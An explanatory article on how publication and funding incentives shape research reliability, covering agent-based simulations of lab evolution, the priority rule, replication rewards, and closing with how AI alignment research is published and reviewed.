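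"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" simulates 100 labs that never cheat. Labs that put more effort into each study get fewer false positives but run fewer studies. A lab with a false positive rate of 5% starts a study in 62.5% of time steps, while a lab with a rate of 20% starts one in 76.5%. Journals in the model publish only positive results. If a tenth of hypotheses are true and both labs detect 80% of true effects, the first lab publishes about 78 papers in 1,000 steps and the second about 199. New labs are more likely to copy the methods of labs that publish more, so over many generations effort collapses and false findings fill the literature. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it.

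For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), the lead programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written description before looking at the original code. The main result held. Comparing the two versions exposed a coding error in how labs chose whether to replicate, but correcting it did not change the conclusion.

### The 2019 simulation

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) extended this work to ask whether journals and funders could stop the decline while universities kept rewarding long publication lists. They again used 100 labs, with a base rate of 0.1 and power of 0.8. Every lab began with a false positive rate of 0.05 and enough money for ten studies. Each round had three stages.

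In the science stage, every lab that has money tests one hypothesis. Journals print all positive results but only a share *p* of negative ones, so *p* = 0 means complete publication bias and *p* = 1 means none. Peer reviewers also block a share *r* of wrong results, whether false positives or failures to detect a real effect.

In the evolution stage, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. A new lab replaces it and copies the false positive rate of the most published lab among another random ten, with a random change that is usually about one percentage point or less.

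In the grant stage, ten randomly chosen labs apply for one grant, which pays for 10, 35, 60 or 85 studies depending on the run. The funder may choose the lab with the most papers, the one with the lowest false positive rate, or any lab at random. Under a modified lottery, the funder draws at random among applicants whose false positive rate is no higher than a threshold, *A*. If *A* = 1, every applicant qualifies, which makes it a pure lottery.

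Smaldino and colleagues ran each combination of settings 50 times, for ten million rounds each. They tracked the labs' average false positive rate as a measure of how well scientists work. They also tracked the literature's false discovery rate, which is the share of published results that are wrong, including false negatives.

### One generation with two labs

A lab can publish more papers than another even though its results are less reliable. Suppose two labs each run 100 studies, and ten of each lab's hypotheses are true. The first lab has a false positive rate of 5% and the second 30%. Both detect eight of the ten real effects. On average, the first lab also gets 4.5 false positives and the second gets 27. If journals print only positive results and reviewers catch no errors, the first lab publishes an average of 12.5 papers and the second publishes 35.

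When a place opens for a new lab, the lab with a 30% false positive rate has the longer publication list, so the new lab comes from it and will have a false positive rate close to 30%. The table repeats the calculation for journals that publish more negative results or catch more errors.

| Negative results printed (*p*) | Errors caught (*r*) | Papers from the 5% lab | Papers from the 30% lab | Share of all published results that are wrong | Lab that leaves the successor |
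|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 35.0 | 66% | 30% lab |
| 0.9 | 0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 19% | 30% lab |
| 0 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 16% | 30% lab |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 21% | 30% lab |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 11% | 5% lab |

Printing 90% of negative results cuts the share of wrong findings from 66% to 19%. But the 30% lab still publishes slightly more than the 5% lab, so it still produces the successor. If the 5% lab closes, both labs in the next generation have rates of about 30%, and the share of wrong findings rises to 31% under the same journal policy.

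The turning point follows from the simulation's rules. For a lab with false positive rate *a*,

chance of publishing a study of a false hypothesis = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*p*.

A higher *a* increases this chance whenever *p* + *r* is less than 1. Journals that raise *p* and *r* at the same pace would therefore have to print more than half of all negative results and catch more than half of all errors before careful labs had any advantage.

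### What cleaned the literature and what changed the labs

The full simulation followed the same pattern. Funding by publication record led to a runaway rise in false discoveries. A pure lottery slowed the rise but ended up no better, because it didn't help careful labs compete with labs that had more papers.

Publishing negative results improved the labs only when journals printed them almost as often as positive ones. Negative results also need to carry almost as much prestige. If journals print every null result but hiring committees count each one as half a paper, the effect is like setting *p* at 0.5. Better peer review improved the labs by itself only when it was nearly perfect. Otherwise, it lowered the false discovery rate of the literature while the labs' false positive rates stayed high. The two reforms worked better together, but for most combinations of *p* and *r* they still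 improved the literature much more than the labs.

Smaldino and colleagues think a literature cleaned up by journals' standards is fragile. If journals relaxed those standards, labs that had never improved their research could quickly fill the literature with false findings again.

Funding changed the labs more when it rewarded rigour. Giving every grant to the applicant with the lowest false positive rate kept both measures low, at least when grants were small, but the community published fewer papers. Giving only about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous labs and the rest at random also brought benefits.

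A modified funding lottery could reduce false discoveries even if it excluded only labs with false positive rates of 30% or more. In many cases, this threshold cut the false discovery rate by 60% compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record.

The threshold probably can't achieve this without help from journals. Labs below it still gain by publishing more, so their false positive rates should drift up towards 30%. At that rate 77% of positive results are wrong, as in the two-lab example. If labs under a pure lottery ended up calling every hypothesis true, 92% of their positive results would be wrong, so the threshold would bring a relative cut of only 16%. With *p* and *r* both at 0.4, however, the same two communities would have false discovery rates of 87% and 33%, a cut of 62%. On this reading, the lottery's threshold keeps labs' false positive rates from rising above 30%,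 and journals remove many of the errors those labs produce, though the labs would still be six times as prone to false positives as when they started.

Grant size matters because it determines how often labs need new funding. One of the 100 labs closes in each round, so the average lab lasts 100 rounds. With grants worth ten studies, a lab that wins nothing stops after its first ten studies. A careful lab that keeps winning grants can run several times as many, which makes up for its lower rate of positive results. With grants worth 85 studies, one grant plus the starting money pays for 95 studies. Labs can run only one study per round, so that lasts almost a whole career and further grants add very little. Luck partly determines which labs get that first large grant, and the funded labs then compete on papers per study, which favours higher false positive rates. Funders who want to reward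 rigour should therefore prefer smaller, more frequent grants, or check labs' methods during long ones.

### Credit for second place and the cost of starting a study

In the 2019 simulation, every study takes the same time, so labs cannot gain by rushing. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated scientists who differ in how large a sample they collect in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science* (2021). Larger samples give more statistical power but take longer to collect, so a competitor may publish first. When the first to publish got most of the credit, the population evolved towards small samples.

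Giving more credit to scientists who finish second reduced this effect. *eLife* and all the PLOS journals already offer such credit through "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish findings identical to those just published elsewhere.

Samples also grew when each study took longer to prepare. If each participant takes a day to test, a scientist can run five studies of 20 people in the time a rival needs for one study of 100. If every study also needs 50 days of preparation, the small study takes 70 days and the large one 150, so the scientist can run only about two small studies in the time the rival needs for one large one. Preregistration and registered reports add preparation time. The delay that researchers complain about may therefore do some good by reducing the advantage of running many small studies, and faster journal decisions could do harm by increasing it.

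In the simulation, however, larger rewards for negative results led to smaller samples. Tiokhin explains in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that publications earned the same reward regardless of the study's power. If null results are well rewarded, the easiest way to earn credit is to run many small studies and publish every result, including failures to detect real effects.

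This seems to contradict the 2019 simulation, in which publishing negative results helped. But Smaldino and colleagues fixed power at 0.8, so their labs could not gain by running smaller studies. In real research both effects could occur. Rewarding null results removes the advantage of false positives, but it also rewards underpowered studies unless someone checks the sample size. Registered reports therefore look better than a policy of accepting null results, because many journals that offer them ask for high power before they promise to publish.

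An experiment with human participants gives some support to the claim that competition lowers quality. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), players who competed to answer first gathered less information and guessed less accurately. In one version, players had to solve arithmetic problems to get the information, and competition did not detectably make them solve the problems faster. This result does not support the view that racing to be first makes people work harder, though a game is a poor guide to how scientists choose problems.

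Hill and Stein tested the idea on protein structures, whose quality can be measured objectively, for example by how fine a detail the data resolve. They used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would earn. Structures near the top in predicted citations were 60% more likely to be involved in a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

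The drop in quality was smaller among publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, while other scientists publish more than 80%. This suggests that the drop doesn't occur only because important proteins are harder to work on. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields. Those told to imagine a very competitive project expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

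A field can end up with a sound published record and still waste a great deal of money. In structural biology, later teams usually solve the same protein again, and most of the lost quality returns. But this nearly always takes a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

The possible effect of scoop protection depends on how much credit scientists now lose by finishing second. The average loss in citations to the paper itself is moderate, but in their study of races, Hill and Stein found that scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, with a loss of 34% for newcomers and 16% for experienced scientists. Scientists expected only 67% of scooped papers to be published, when the actual figure was 85%. If scientists rush because they overestimate the risk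 of not being published, journals might improve some research just by publicising how often they accept scooped papers.

### When pressure to publish rewards care

Another simulation gave a more hopeful result. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, point out that labs in the earlier work draw hypotheses at random. Real scientists can read the literature and develop theories before deciding what to test. Their model therefore lets effort improve the choice of hypothesis as well as the test. At minimum effort, 1% of a lab's hypotheses are true. Doubling that effort raises the share to 13%, and multiplying it by ten raises it to about 23%. The limit is 25%.

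In a model where labs were still under pressure to publish and journals printed only positive results, labs nevertheless evolved towards high effort and low false positive rates. The improvement came from having to work for good hypotheses. When every lab could get hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true without any effort, methods declined just as they did when only 1% of hypotheses were true.

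A rough example, with power held at 0.8, shows why. A careful lab with 25% true hypotheses and a false positive rate of 5% gets about 24 positive results from 100 studies. If it cuts corners slightly, so that 20% of its hypotheses are true and its false positive rate is 7%, it gets only about 22 and so publishes fewer papers. But a lab that gives up on theory, with 1% true hypotheses and a false positive rate of 30%, gets about 30. Total carelessness still produces more positive results than careful work, and a community that has reached it tends to stay there.

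Stewart and Plotkin find the same two stable outcomes. Which one a field reaches depends on its starting point, how reliable its methods can be, and how much theory helps researchers tell promising hypotheses from poor ones. Fields with vague theories are in the worst position. Stewart and Plotkin's result contradicts the claim that pressure to publish must ruin methods, but gives no reason to think a field already in trouble will recover without intervention.

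### Whether the assumptions hold

To keep their 2019 simulation manageable, Smaldino and colleagues assumed that careful work takes no longer than careless work. They say that dropping this assumption would probably make the reforms less effective. In the 2016 simulation, where careful work does take longer, a lab with a 20% false positive rate completes 22% more studies than one with a 5% rate. Even if journals printed every result, the less careful lab would still publish 22% more papers and leave more successors, so perfect openness to negative results would no longer protect careful labs. Checking data and collecting large samples take time, so the 2019 results for journal reforms are probably too optimistic.

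The modified lottery also relies on funders knowing each applicant's false positive rate. They could estimate it by repeating some of a lab's findings, but this would be expensive and unreliable. In the two-lab example, 36% of positive findings are wrong at the lab with a 5% false positive rate, compared with 77% at the lab with a 30% rate. Suppose a funder repeated five positive findings from each lab, judged each one correctly, and excluded any lab with three or more failures. It would exclude the 30% lab about 92% of the time and the 5% lab about 25% of the time. The Dutch council paid €125,000 per replication project, so checking one lab at that price would cost €625,000.

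Funders could instead look for signs of rigour, such as preregistration, open data and a strong theoretical basis. These are easier to check, but labs can adopt them without becoming more careful. Some papers with open-data badges, for example, have incomplete datasets. Smaldino and colleagues warn that rewarding such signs without a commitment to rigour would repeat the mistake of counting papers. The quality thresholds in real grant lotteries also don't measure false positive rates, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of what those lotteries achieve.

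The simulations also treat every hypothesis as simply true or false. A study that detects a real effect but greatly exaggerates its size therefore counts as a success, though the exaggeration could mislead a doctor choosing a treatment. The simulations don't distinguish important findings from trivial ones either. A lab could keep its false positive rate low by testing only what everyone already believes, and a funder that rewarded rigour alone would support it.

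The simulations also underestimate how much journals can improve research, because each simulated lab keeps the methods it was founded with and a journal can only accept or reject what the lab sends. Real researchers learn during their careers, and some reforms take effect before a study is finished. Reviewers of a registered report can demand a larger sample before the study begins. Preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than similar studies without preregistration, and researchers publishing in *Cognition* began depositing usable data when the journal required it. Both are changes in what researchers did, although the preregistered studies may have had larger samples because more careful researchers chose to preregister.

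Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that careers depend on more than the number of papers. Scientists value their colleagues' respect, and some committees read candidates' work closely. Where these matter enough, they could keep standards high despite the pressure to publish. In the 2019 simulation, weaker selection for publications made the results slightly less dramatic but did not change the pattern.

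### Predictions that real data could check

If writing a registered report changes how researchers work, their later ordinary papers should have larger samples and fewer positive results than their earlier ones, whereas researchers should return to their old methods if the format only filters what gets published. Comparing researchers' work before and after their first registered report would provide some evidence, but those who try the format may already have been improving. The Center for Open Science's trial, which randomly assigns researchers to registered reports or preregistration, offers a better test if someone follows the participants' later work.

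Scoop protection should narrow the gap in quality between structures of important and unimportant proteins. The protein database records a date and quality scores for every structure, so economists could compare the gap before and after journals adopted the policy. The effect may be hard to see, because scientists don't know which journal will publish their work when they start a project, and many journals offer no protection.

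The two simulations that differ on negative results also predict different sample sizes. Journals such as *PLOS ONE* accept sound studies whatever their results. If Tiokhin and colleagues are right, authors who start publishing there should run smaller studies than before, unless reviewers insist on adequate statistical power. Authors with small studies may choose these journals anyway, so a useful comparison would follow the same authors over time.

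The central claim, that methods pass from supervisors to students and spread through hiring, is testable too. Researchers could record the sample sizes used in a few hundred labs, then track which labs' students got permanent jobs and what sample sizes those students used in their own labs. If the claim is right, students should use sample sizes similar to their supervisors', and labs with smaller samples should place more students in permanent jobs, at least in fields where hiring committees count papers. Large replication projects could show whether the labs' findings held up, but one the size of SCORE, with 164 papers, would probably include too few supervisors and students from the same lab to show a pattern.

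## How much credit should go to novelty and how much to replication

Replication uses money and time that could go into testing new ideas. How much credit it should earn therefore depends partly on how much science gains when researchers compete to be first. Well before the large replication projects began, philosophers had argued that science gains a great deal from this competition.

### Why reward only the first finder

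In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist a better chance, so chemists who care only about using the best method all choose it. If only model-building can solve the problem, they will never succeed.

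Suppose chemists want a prize that goes to whoever finds a molecule's structure. Crystallography is the better method, but so many chemists use it that each has only a small chance of winning. Some will do better by switching to model-building, where they have fewer rivals. Selfish chemists may therefore divide the work between the two methods better than high-minded ones.

Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work. In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* chemists is

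*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra staff help. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *p* is 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, and *k* is 0.05. If everyone uses crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. The best possible split, with 57 chemists on crystallography and 43 on models, raises this to 83%. Prize-seekers stop switching when 72 are on crystallography and 28 on models, which gives 81%.

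Self-interest doesn't always work this well. If a method makes progress only when many people use it, a single chemist who switches to it gains nothing, so everyone may stay with the popular one. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by moving their students to the new method together.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, is especially good at dividing scientists among projects when a second success adds little to the first. For example, once one team has found a vaccine, society gains much less from another team finding the same one. Crediting both teams equally would attract scientists to projects that are likely to finish second. Under the priority rule, more scientists join the projects with the best prospects, but some still choose less crowded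 ones.

These results depend on the details of the models. According to Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes both Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave differently. A second success can also be valuable. For example, when structural biologists solve a protein's structure again, they recover most of the quality lost in the race to be first.

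Both arguments also leave out false findings, so nobody in these models can win the prize with a false positive. Kitcher's chemists can recognise whether an answer is correct. When Kitcher extends the argument to competing theories, he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true, which he calls a "very optimistic assumption".

### Romero's reply

Romero argues that in experimental science, whoever reports a finding first may take all the credit without contributing anything reliable. Reviewers can check whether an experiment seems well designed, but they don't repeat it. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, as evidence for extrasensory perception. In one, participants were better at remembering words that they practised only after the memory test. Four reviewers and two editors had assessed the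 paper before a leading social psychology journal published it.

Three laboratories then repeated one of the experiments and did not find the effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper and *Psychological Science* both rejected their paper because neither accepted direct replications. The original journal did publish another team's failed replication, perhaps because that paper also combined the results of earlier attempts.

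Romero points out that a null result is usually inconclusive, so a scientist who fails to replicate a famous colleague's finding has to argue that the effect does not exist, and the statistical rules for doing so are controversial. That makes it hard to prove the colleague wrong, which in theory should earn a lot of credit. A successful replication is easier to interpret, but editors don't consider it new. Direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences.

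Researchers may lose little if their findings are wrong. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies in the late 2000s and confirmed the findings of only 11%. The studies it could not confirm were cited about as often as those it could.

Defenders of the priority rule can reply that scientists check any result they want to build on. In *How should novelty be valued in science?*, the biologist Cohen describes the philosopher David Hull's view that this checking balances the rush to publish, because authors who know that rivals will test their results have a reason to get them right. Cohen worries that funders and journals have upset this balance by demanding novelty on top of priority. If everyone tries to be as different as possible, scientists may also spread themselves too thinly across research programmes, the opposite of the crowding that worried Kitcher.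 Cohen would instead reward models that make accurate quantitative predictions, novel or not.

Romero accepts that the older defence may suit the physics and mathematics examples that sociologists first used to describe the priority rule. The disagreement is mainly about fields where a false finding can look just like a true one and repeating a study is expensive.

### Replicating 125 findings or testing 125 new hypotheses

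The 1,000 tests in Colquhoun's example produce 80 true positive findings and 45 false ones, so a positive finding has a 64% chance of being true. If independent teams repeated all 125 positive studies with the same power (0.8) and false positive rate (0.05), they would confirm 64 true findings and about two false ones, so a finding that passed one replication would be about 97% likely to be true.

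The replications will also fail for 43 false findings and 16 true ones, so a finding that fails one replication still has a 27% chance of being true.

If researchers instead spent the same effort on 125 new hypotheses, they would get about ten true positive findings and six false ones. Which choice is better depends on how much harm false findings do. Suppose that each true finding people rely on does one unit of good, that each false one does *h* units of harm, and that people rely on every positive finding unless a replication fails. The new tests add 10 − 5.6*h* units. The replications add 42.75*h* − 16, because people stop relying on 43 false findings but also on 16 true ones. Replication is the better choice if

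42.75*h* − 16 > 10 − 5.6*h*, or *h* > 0.54.

So at a base rate of 10%, replicating everything is worthwhile if the harm from a false finding is more than about half the benefit of a true one. Even if a replication costs twice as much as a new test, this threshold rises only from about 0.5 to 0.67. The base rate affects the threshold far more than the cost of replication does, as the table shows.

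| Share of tested hypotheses that are true | Positive findings per 1,000 tests | Chance a positive is true | Chance after one successful replication | Findings from the same number of new tests | Replication is better if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 14% | 72% | 0.5 true, 3 false | 0.04 |
| 10% | 125 | 64% | 97% | 10 true, 6 false | 0.54 |
| 50% | 425 | 94% | 99.6% | 170 true, 11 false | 7.3 |

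When half of all hypotheses are true, replicating everything makes sense only if errors are very harmful, as they may be with a new drug. When only 1% are true, almost any amount of harm from errors is enough to justify it. When 10% are true and a false finding does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a true one does good, people should not act on a new finding until someone replicates it, so it has no practical use before then.

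The base rate also affects how much blame researchers deserve when replications fail. Among equally careful researchers, about 76% of positive findings would replicate at a base rate of 50%, 53% at a base rate of 10% and 15% at a base rate of 1%. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, conclude that the base rate is the main influence on replication rates, and cite the search for effective drugs as a field where true effects are rare. If employers rewarded scientists for the share of their findings that replicated, scientists could improve their scores just by avoiding hypotheses that are unlikely to be true.

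### Which results researchers need to see

McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, model a community in which each researcher either tests a new hypothesis or retests a published one. Each hypothesis has a tally, the number of published positive results minus published negative ones. The model gives the probability that a hypothesis with a given tally is true.

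Their optimistic scenario has the same base rate, power and false positive rate as Colquhoun's example, and in it most hypotheses with a tally of two are true. In their pessimistic scenario, only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, power is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.1, so a hypothesis needs a tally of at least five to be more likely true than false.

Replications are less useful in the pessimistic scenario because they have the same weaknesses as the original studies. P-hacking also makes them less useful. At a false positive rate of 0.30, a positive finding in Colquhoun's example has only a 23% chance of being true. A successful honest replication would raise this to 83%, but one p-hacked as much as the original study would raise it only to 44%. Rewarding replications without checking their quality could therefore give people confidence in findings that are mostly false.

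In the model, doing more replications barely changes how much researchers can trust a hypothesis with a given tally. It mainly increases the number of hypotheses that reach a high tally. A field that does few replications can still have some very reliable findings, but not many.

McElreath and Smaldino also find that publishing everything is rarely best. Failed replications should be published unless the false positive rate is above 50%, but leaving some new negative results unpublished can make the published tallies more reliable. One reason is that replicators in the basic model choose published hypotheses at random. If journals published all 1,000 results in Colquhoun's example, seven in eight replications would go to hypotheses that had already tested negative, 98% of which are false, and few would go to the positive findings. Replicators who chose positive findings instead would avoid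 much of this problem.

Leaving some successful replications unpublished can also help, at least when true hypotheses and replications are both rare. This doesn't mean that journals should print only failed replications, because researchers in the model don't respond to incentives, and real replicators who could publish only failures would have a reason to find them. The model also leaves out careers, so it doesn't include the help that publishing negative results gave careful labs in the 2019 simulation.

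### Replicating only what attracts interest

Not all 125 findings need to be replicated. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) simulated two policies. Under the first, researchers repeat every significant result themselves and publish it only if it holds up. Under the second, they publish after a single study, and other researchers replicate the findings that interest them. The simulation modeled interest using citations in psychology, with a threshold around the most cited 10% of papers.

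One simulation compared replicating studies before publication with publishing first and replicating only the findings that attracted interest. Each run began with 100 studies, and 9% of possible effects were real. Both policies found the same number of true, interesting effects, but replicating before publication took about ten more studies, or roughly 10% of the total effort. When a perfect theory guided researchers to real effects, replicating before publication took nearly 40% more studies, because more of the initial results were significant and researchers had to repeat more studies that nobody turned out to care about.

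In Colquhoun's example, repeating all 125 findings brings the total to 1,125 studies. Repeating only the most interesting tenth takes 12 or 13 replications, about 112 fewer, but leaves about 40 false findings unrepeated. Replicating the less interesting findings before publication would catch about 38 of these, with roughly three replications for each one caught. Those replications are wasted if other scientists ignore the findings. But if a typical false finding leads others to waste more than three studies, replicating first takes fewer studies overall.

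Lewandowsky and Oberauer assume that a paper's citations are unrelated to whether it will replicate, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that less reliable papers get more citations. If they are right, replicating the papers that attract interest would catch a disproportionate share of false findings. However, the most widely read papers would also be the least reliable until the replications were done.

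The second policy also requires someone to do the replications and other scientists to notice the results. Lewandowsky and Oberauer report that their conclusion holds under some questionable research practices and even fraud. But they assume that the community will replicate what interests it, and Romero argues that researchers have little reason to replicate studies.

### Why honest scientists publish too early

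Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, shows that credit can lead scientists to publish too early even without p-hacking, fraud or a preference for positive results. In the model, a scientist decides how confident to be in a result before submitting it. Reaching a confidence of *p* takes longer as *p* rises, and certainty would take forever. If the scientist completes *s*(*p*) papers a year at that level of confidence, the expected credit per year is

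*s*(*p*) × [*p* × chance of acceptance if right × credit if right + (1 − *p*) × chance of acceptance if wrong × credit if wrong].

The expected benefit to society has the same form, with the social value of a right or wrong paper in place of the credit. Heesen assumes that credit for a correct paper matches its social value, but that a wrong paper earns more credit than it is worth to society. For example, a false claim about a medicine may still earn citations after it has misled doctors. *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print* (Heesen, 2025) proves that, under these assumptions, the level of confidence that is best for the scientist is never higher than the level that is best for society, and is lower outside a few special cases.

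For example, let *s*(*p*) = 1 − *p*², a curve Heesen uses as an illustration. Suppose journals accept half of all correct papers and a quarter of wrong ones. Once accepted, a correct paper earns one unit of credit and does one unit of good, while a wrong one earns half a unit of credit and does half a unit of harm. The scientist will publish when 48% confident, but waiting until 65% would be best for society. Publishing at 48% lets the scientist finish about a third more papers than waiting would.

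If wrong papers earned no credit, the scientist would wait until 58% confident. They would wait until 65% confident only if the credit they lost for a wrong paper equalled the harm it does. Real penalties seem to be much smaller, since Clark and colleagues found that citations fell by only 14% on average after a failed replication.

Even from society's point of view, the best level of confidence to require before publishing a result is below 100%. Extra certainty eventually takes too much time, so a field with no failed replications is probably publishing too slowly.

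Heesen considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. The gap would disappear if reviewers never accepted a wrong paper, but stricter reviewers would also reject more correct ones. Abolishing peer review wouldn't help, because scientists would still have to decide quickly what to read and cite. Limiting the number of papers might slow authors down, but the right limit would differ from one scientist to another. Telling hiring committees which of a candidate's findings have failed to replicate would address the cause more directly, but only if someone has tried to replicate them.

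### Varying the reward for replication

Ventura (2022), in *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications*, treats the reward for replication as a variable. Researchers in the model are either discoverers or replicators, and they copy whichever type earns more credit. If the number of competitors doesn't affect earnings, the better-paid type takes over completely. In a more realistic version, researchers of each type compete for a limited amount of credit, so earnings fall as more people join. The community then settles at

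share who replicate = *R* / (*R* + *D*),

where *R* is the credit for a replication multiplied by the rate at which replicators publish, and *D* is the same quantity for discoverers.

The reward for replication may not have to be large. Repeating all 125 positive findings from 1,000 new tests would take one researcher in nine, if everyone works at the same pace. By Ventura's equation, that share of researchers would choose replication when *R* is an eighth of *D*. Repeating only the most interesting tenth of the findings would require *R* to be about an eightieth of *D*. The reward would have to be dependable, since researchers won't take up replication for one that may not exist next year.

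The equation gives how many replicators a reward will attract, but not how many a field needs. It also treats all replications as equally useful, so a funder could attract the right number of people and still get poor work.

Ventura finds that communities of pure discoverers and pure replicators cannot keep out researchers who do both. This is a problem for proposals to make replication a separate profession, although a funder could use employment contracts to keep the two jobs apart.

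The paper also claims that reducing publication bias would increase the share of replicators, because a negative result earns less credit than a positive one. Discoverers who publish more negative results would earn less on average, making replication relatively attractive. But Ventura assumes that discoverers would still publish the same number of papers. If journals began accepting results that researchers used to leave unpublished, discoverers would publish more papers and might earn more credit in total, which would draw people away from replication. Ventura presents the mechanism as a possibility and suggests comparing the share of replications in journals with and without registered reports.

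### How authors and replicators could game the reward

In *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, Desmond extends Heesen's model to ask how authors would respond if replication became more common. Desmond assumes that authors receive the most credit for a claim that a replication confirms, less for one whose replication gives an unclear result, less again for one that nobody checks, and the least for one that a replication contradicts.

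Authors can therefore protect themselves by making claims that are hard to test. Suppose a claim earns ten units of credit if replication confirms it, five if the result is unclear and none if it fails. If someone is certain to attempt a replication, an author who is 40% sure of a precise claim can expect four units from it. A version too vague to settle would earn five. An author could also choose a claim so minor that nobody would try to replicate it.

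Desmond concludes that if scientists cared only about credit, no reward for replication, however large, could justify them in trusting each other by default. Reviewers and collaborators depend on that trust because they can't redo all of each other's work. Under those conditions, they would have good reason to trust only claims that are both important and easy to test. This is a strong argument against relying on incentives alone, but replication rewards would still make important, easily tested claims more reliable. Sharing raw data and describing procedures in detail make claims easier to test, so employers could give credit for that too.

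Replicators could also game the reward. If a funder pays the same for every replication, the easiest way to earn credit is to repeat cheap studies of widely accepted effects, which adds little knowledge. A funder can avoid this by choosing which studies to replicate or by paying more for difficult ones.

If journals prefer failed replications, a replicator can produce them without faking anything. Teams with power of 0.8 would fail to confirm about 59 of the 125 findings, including 16 true ones. They could raise the number of failures to 107, including 64 true ones, and spend less by using samples so small that power falls to 0.2. A replicator might also run an experiment carelessly on purpose, which would be harder to detect than a small sample. Registered reports would guard against both, especially if reviewers ask for checks that the experiment worked.

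A preference for successful replications creates the opposite temptation. Two laboratories could agree to confirm each other's findings, so that both earn credit for replicating and for having their work replicated. If they confirmed all 125 findings, readers would think each was about 97% likely to be true when the actual probability was still 64%.

An audit might not expose colluding laboratories quickly. If an independent team repeated ten of their confirmed findings with statistical power of 0.8, about five would fail, compared with two or three for honest laboratories. With so few studies, that difference could easily be due to chance. Assigning replications to laboratories at random, or having several laboratories follow the same protocol, would make collusion harder to arrange.

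### Where the models part

Heesen's model and Lewandowsky and Oberauer's model both support publishing some findings before anyone is sure of them. McElreath and Smaldino add that many first findings will be false even if researchers are honest, and that independent replications can identify the false ones if the replications are sound and failed replications get published. Together, these points favour giving new findings some credit straight away and concentrating the rewards for replication on findings that people want to use.

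The models differ in their assumptions about what happens between publication and correction. Kitcher assumes that errors are easy to recognise, and in Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation scientists soon test any finding that interests them. Under those assumptions, errors do little harm, and most credit can safely go to novelty. Heesen assumes that errors harm society more than they harm their authors, and Romero doubts that anyone has enough reason to look for them. If Heesen and Romero are right, replication should be rewarded in its own right, and more so where false findings are common or do serious harm.

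## How alignment research is reviewed and credited

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to detect and control systems that don't. It ranges from theorems about how rational agents behave to experiments that test whether a current model will deceive its users. The field is young, and researchers are still deciding how much credit to give for new ideas and how much for checking old ones.

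### Where alignment researchers publish

Much of the early work appeared on web forums. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, opened under that name in October 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. In an announcement quoted on the EA Forum, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counted 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv. Since then, machine-learning conferences and AI companies have begun to publish far more alignment research, most of it experiments on current models.

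| Venue | What earns credit | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conferences | New methods and results, often better benchmark scores | Months, usually with one deadline a year | Rushed reviewers, little interest in long-term theory |
| Company reports and preprints | Readers' attention, helped by the authors' reputation | Immediate | Often no expert review |
| Workshops | Promising early work | Tied to an event | Weak filtering, and often no formal publication to put on a CV |
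| Alignment Forum | Other users' votes and comments | Comments within hours or days | Deep review only for the most popular posts |
| Traditional journals | A contribution to an established discipline | Slow | Reviewers who often don't know the alignment literature |

Most of these criticisms come from the founders of the Alignment Journal, who had an interest in finding fault with existing venues. But some conference organisers have similar complaints. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on reinforcement learning, replaced its yearly deadline with year-round submissions. It explained that a conference that assigns all its reviewers at once tends to choose people who are available rather than people who know the subject. Conferences have also grown quickly. *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process* (2026) reports that one neural-network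 conference received 5,526 papers, about twice as many as at its previous meeting, and needed 7,877 reviewers.

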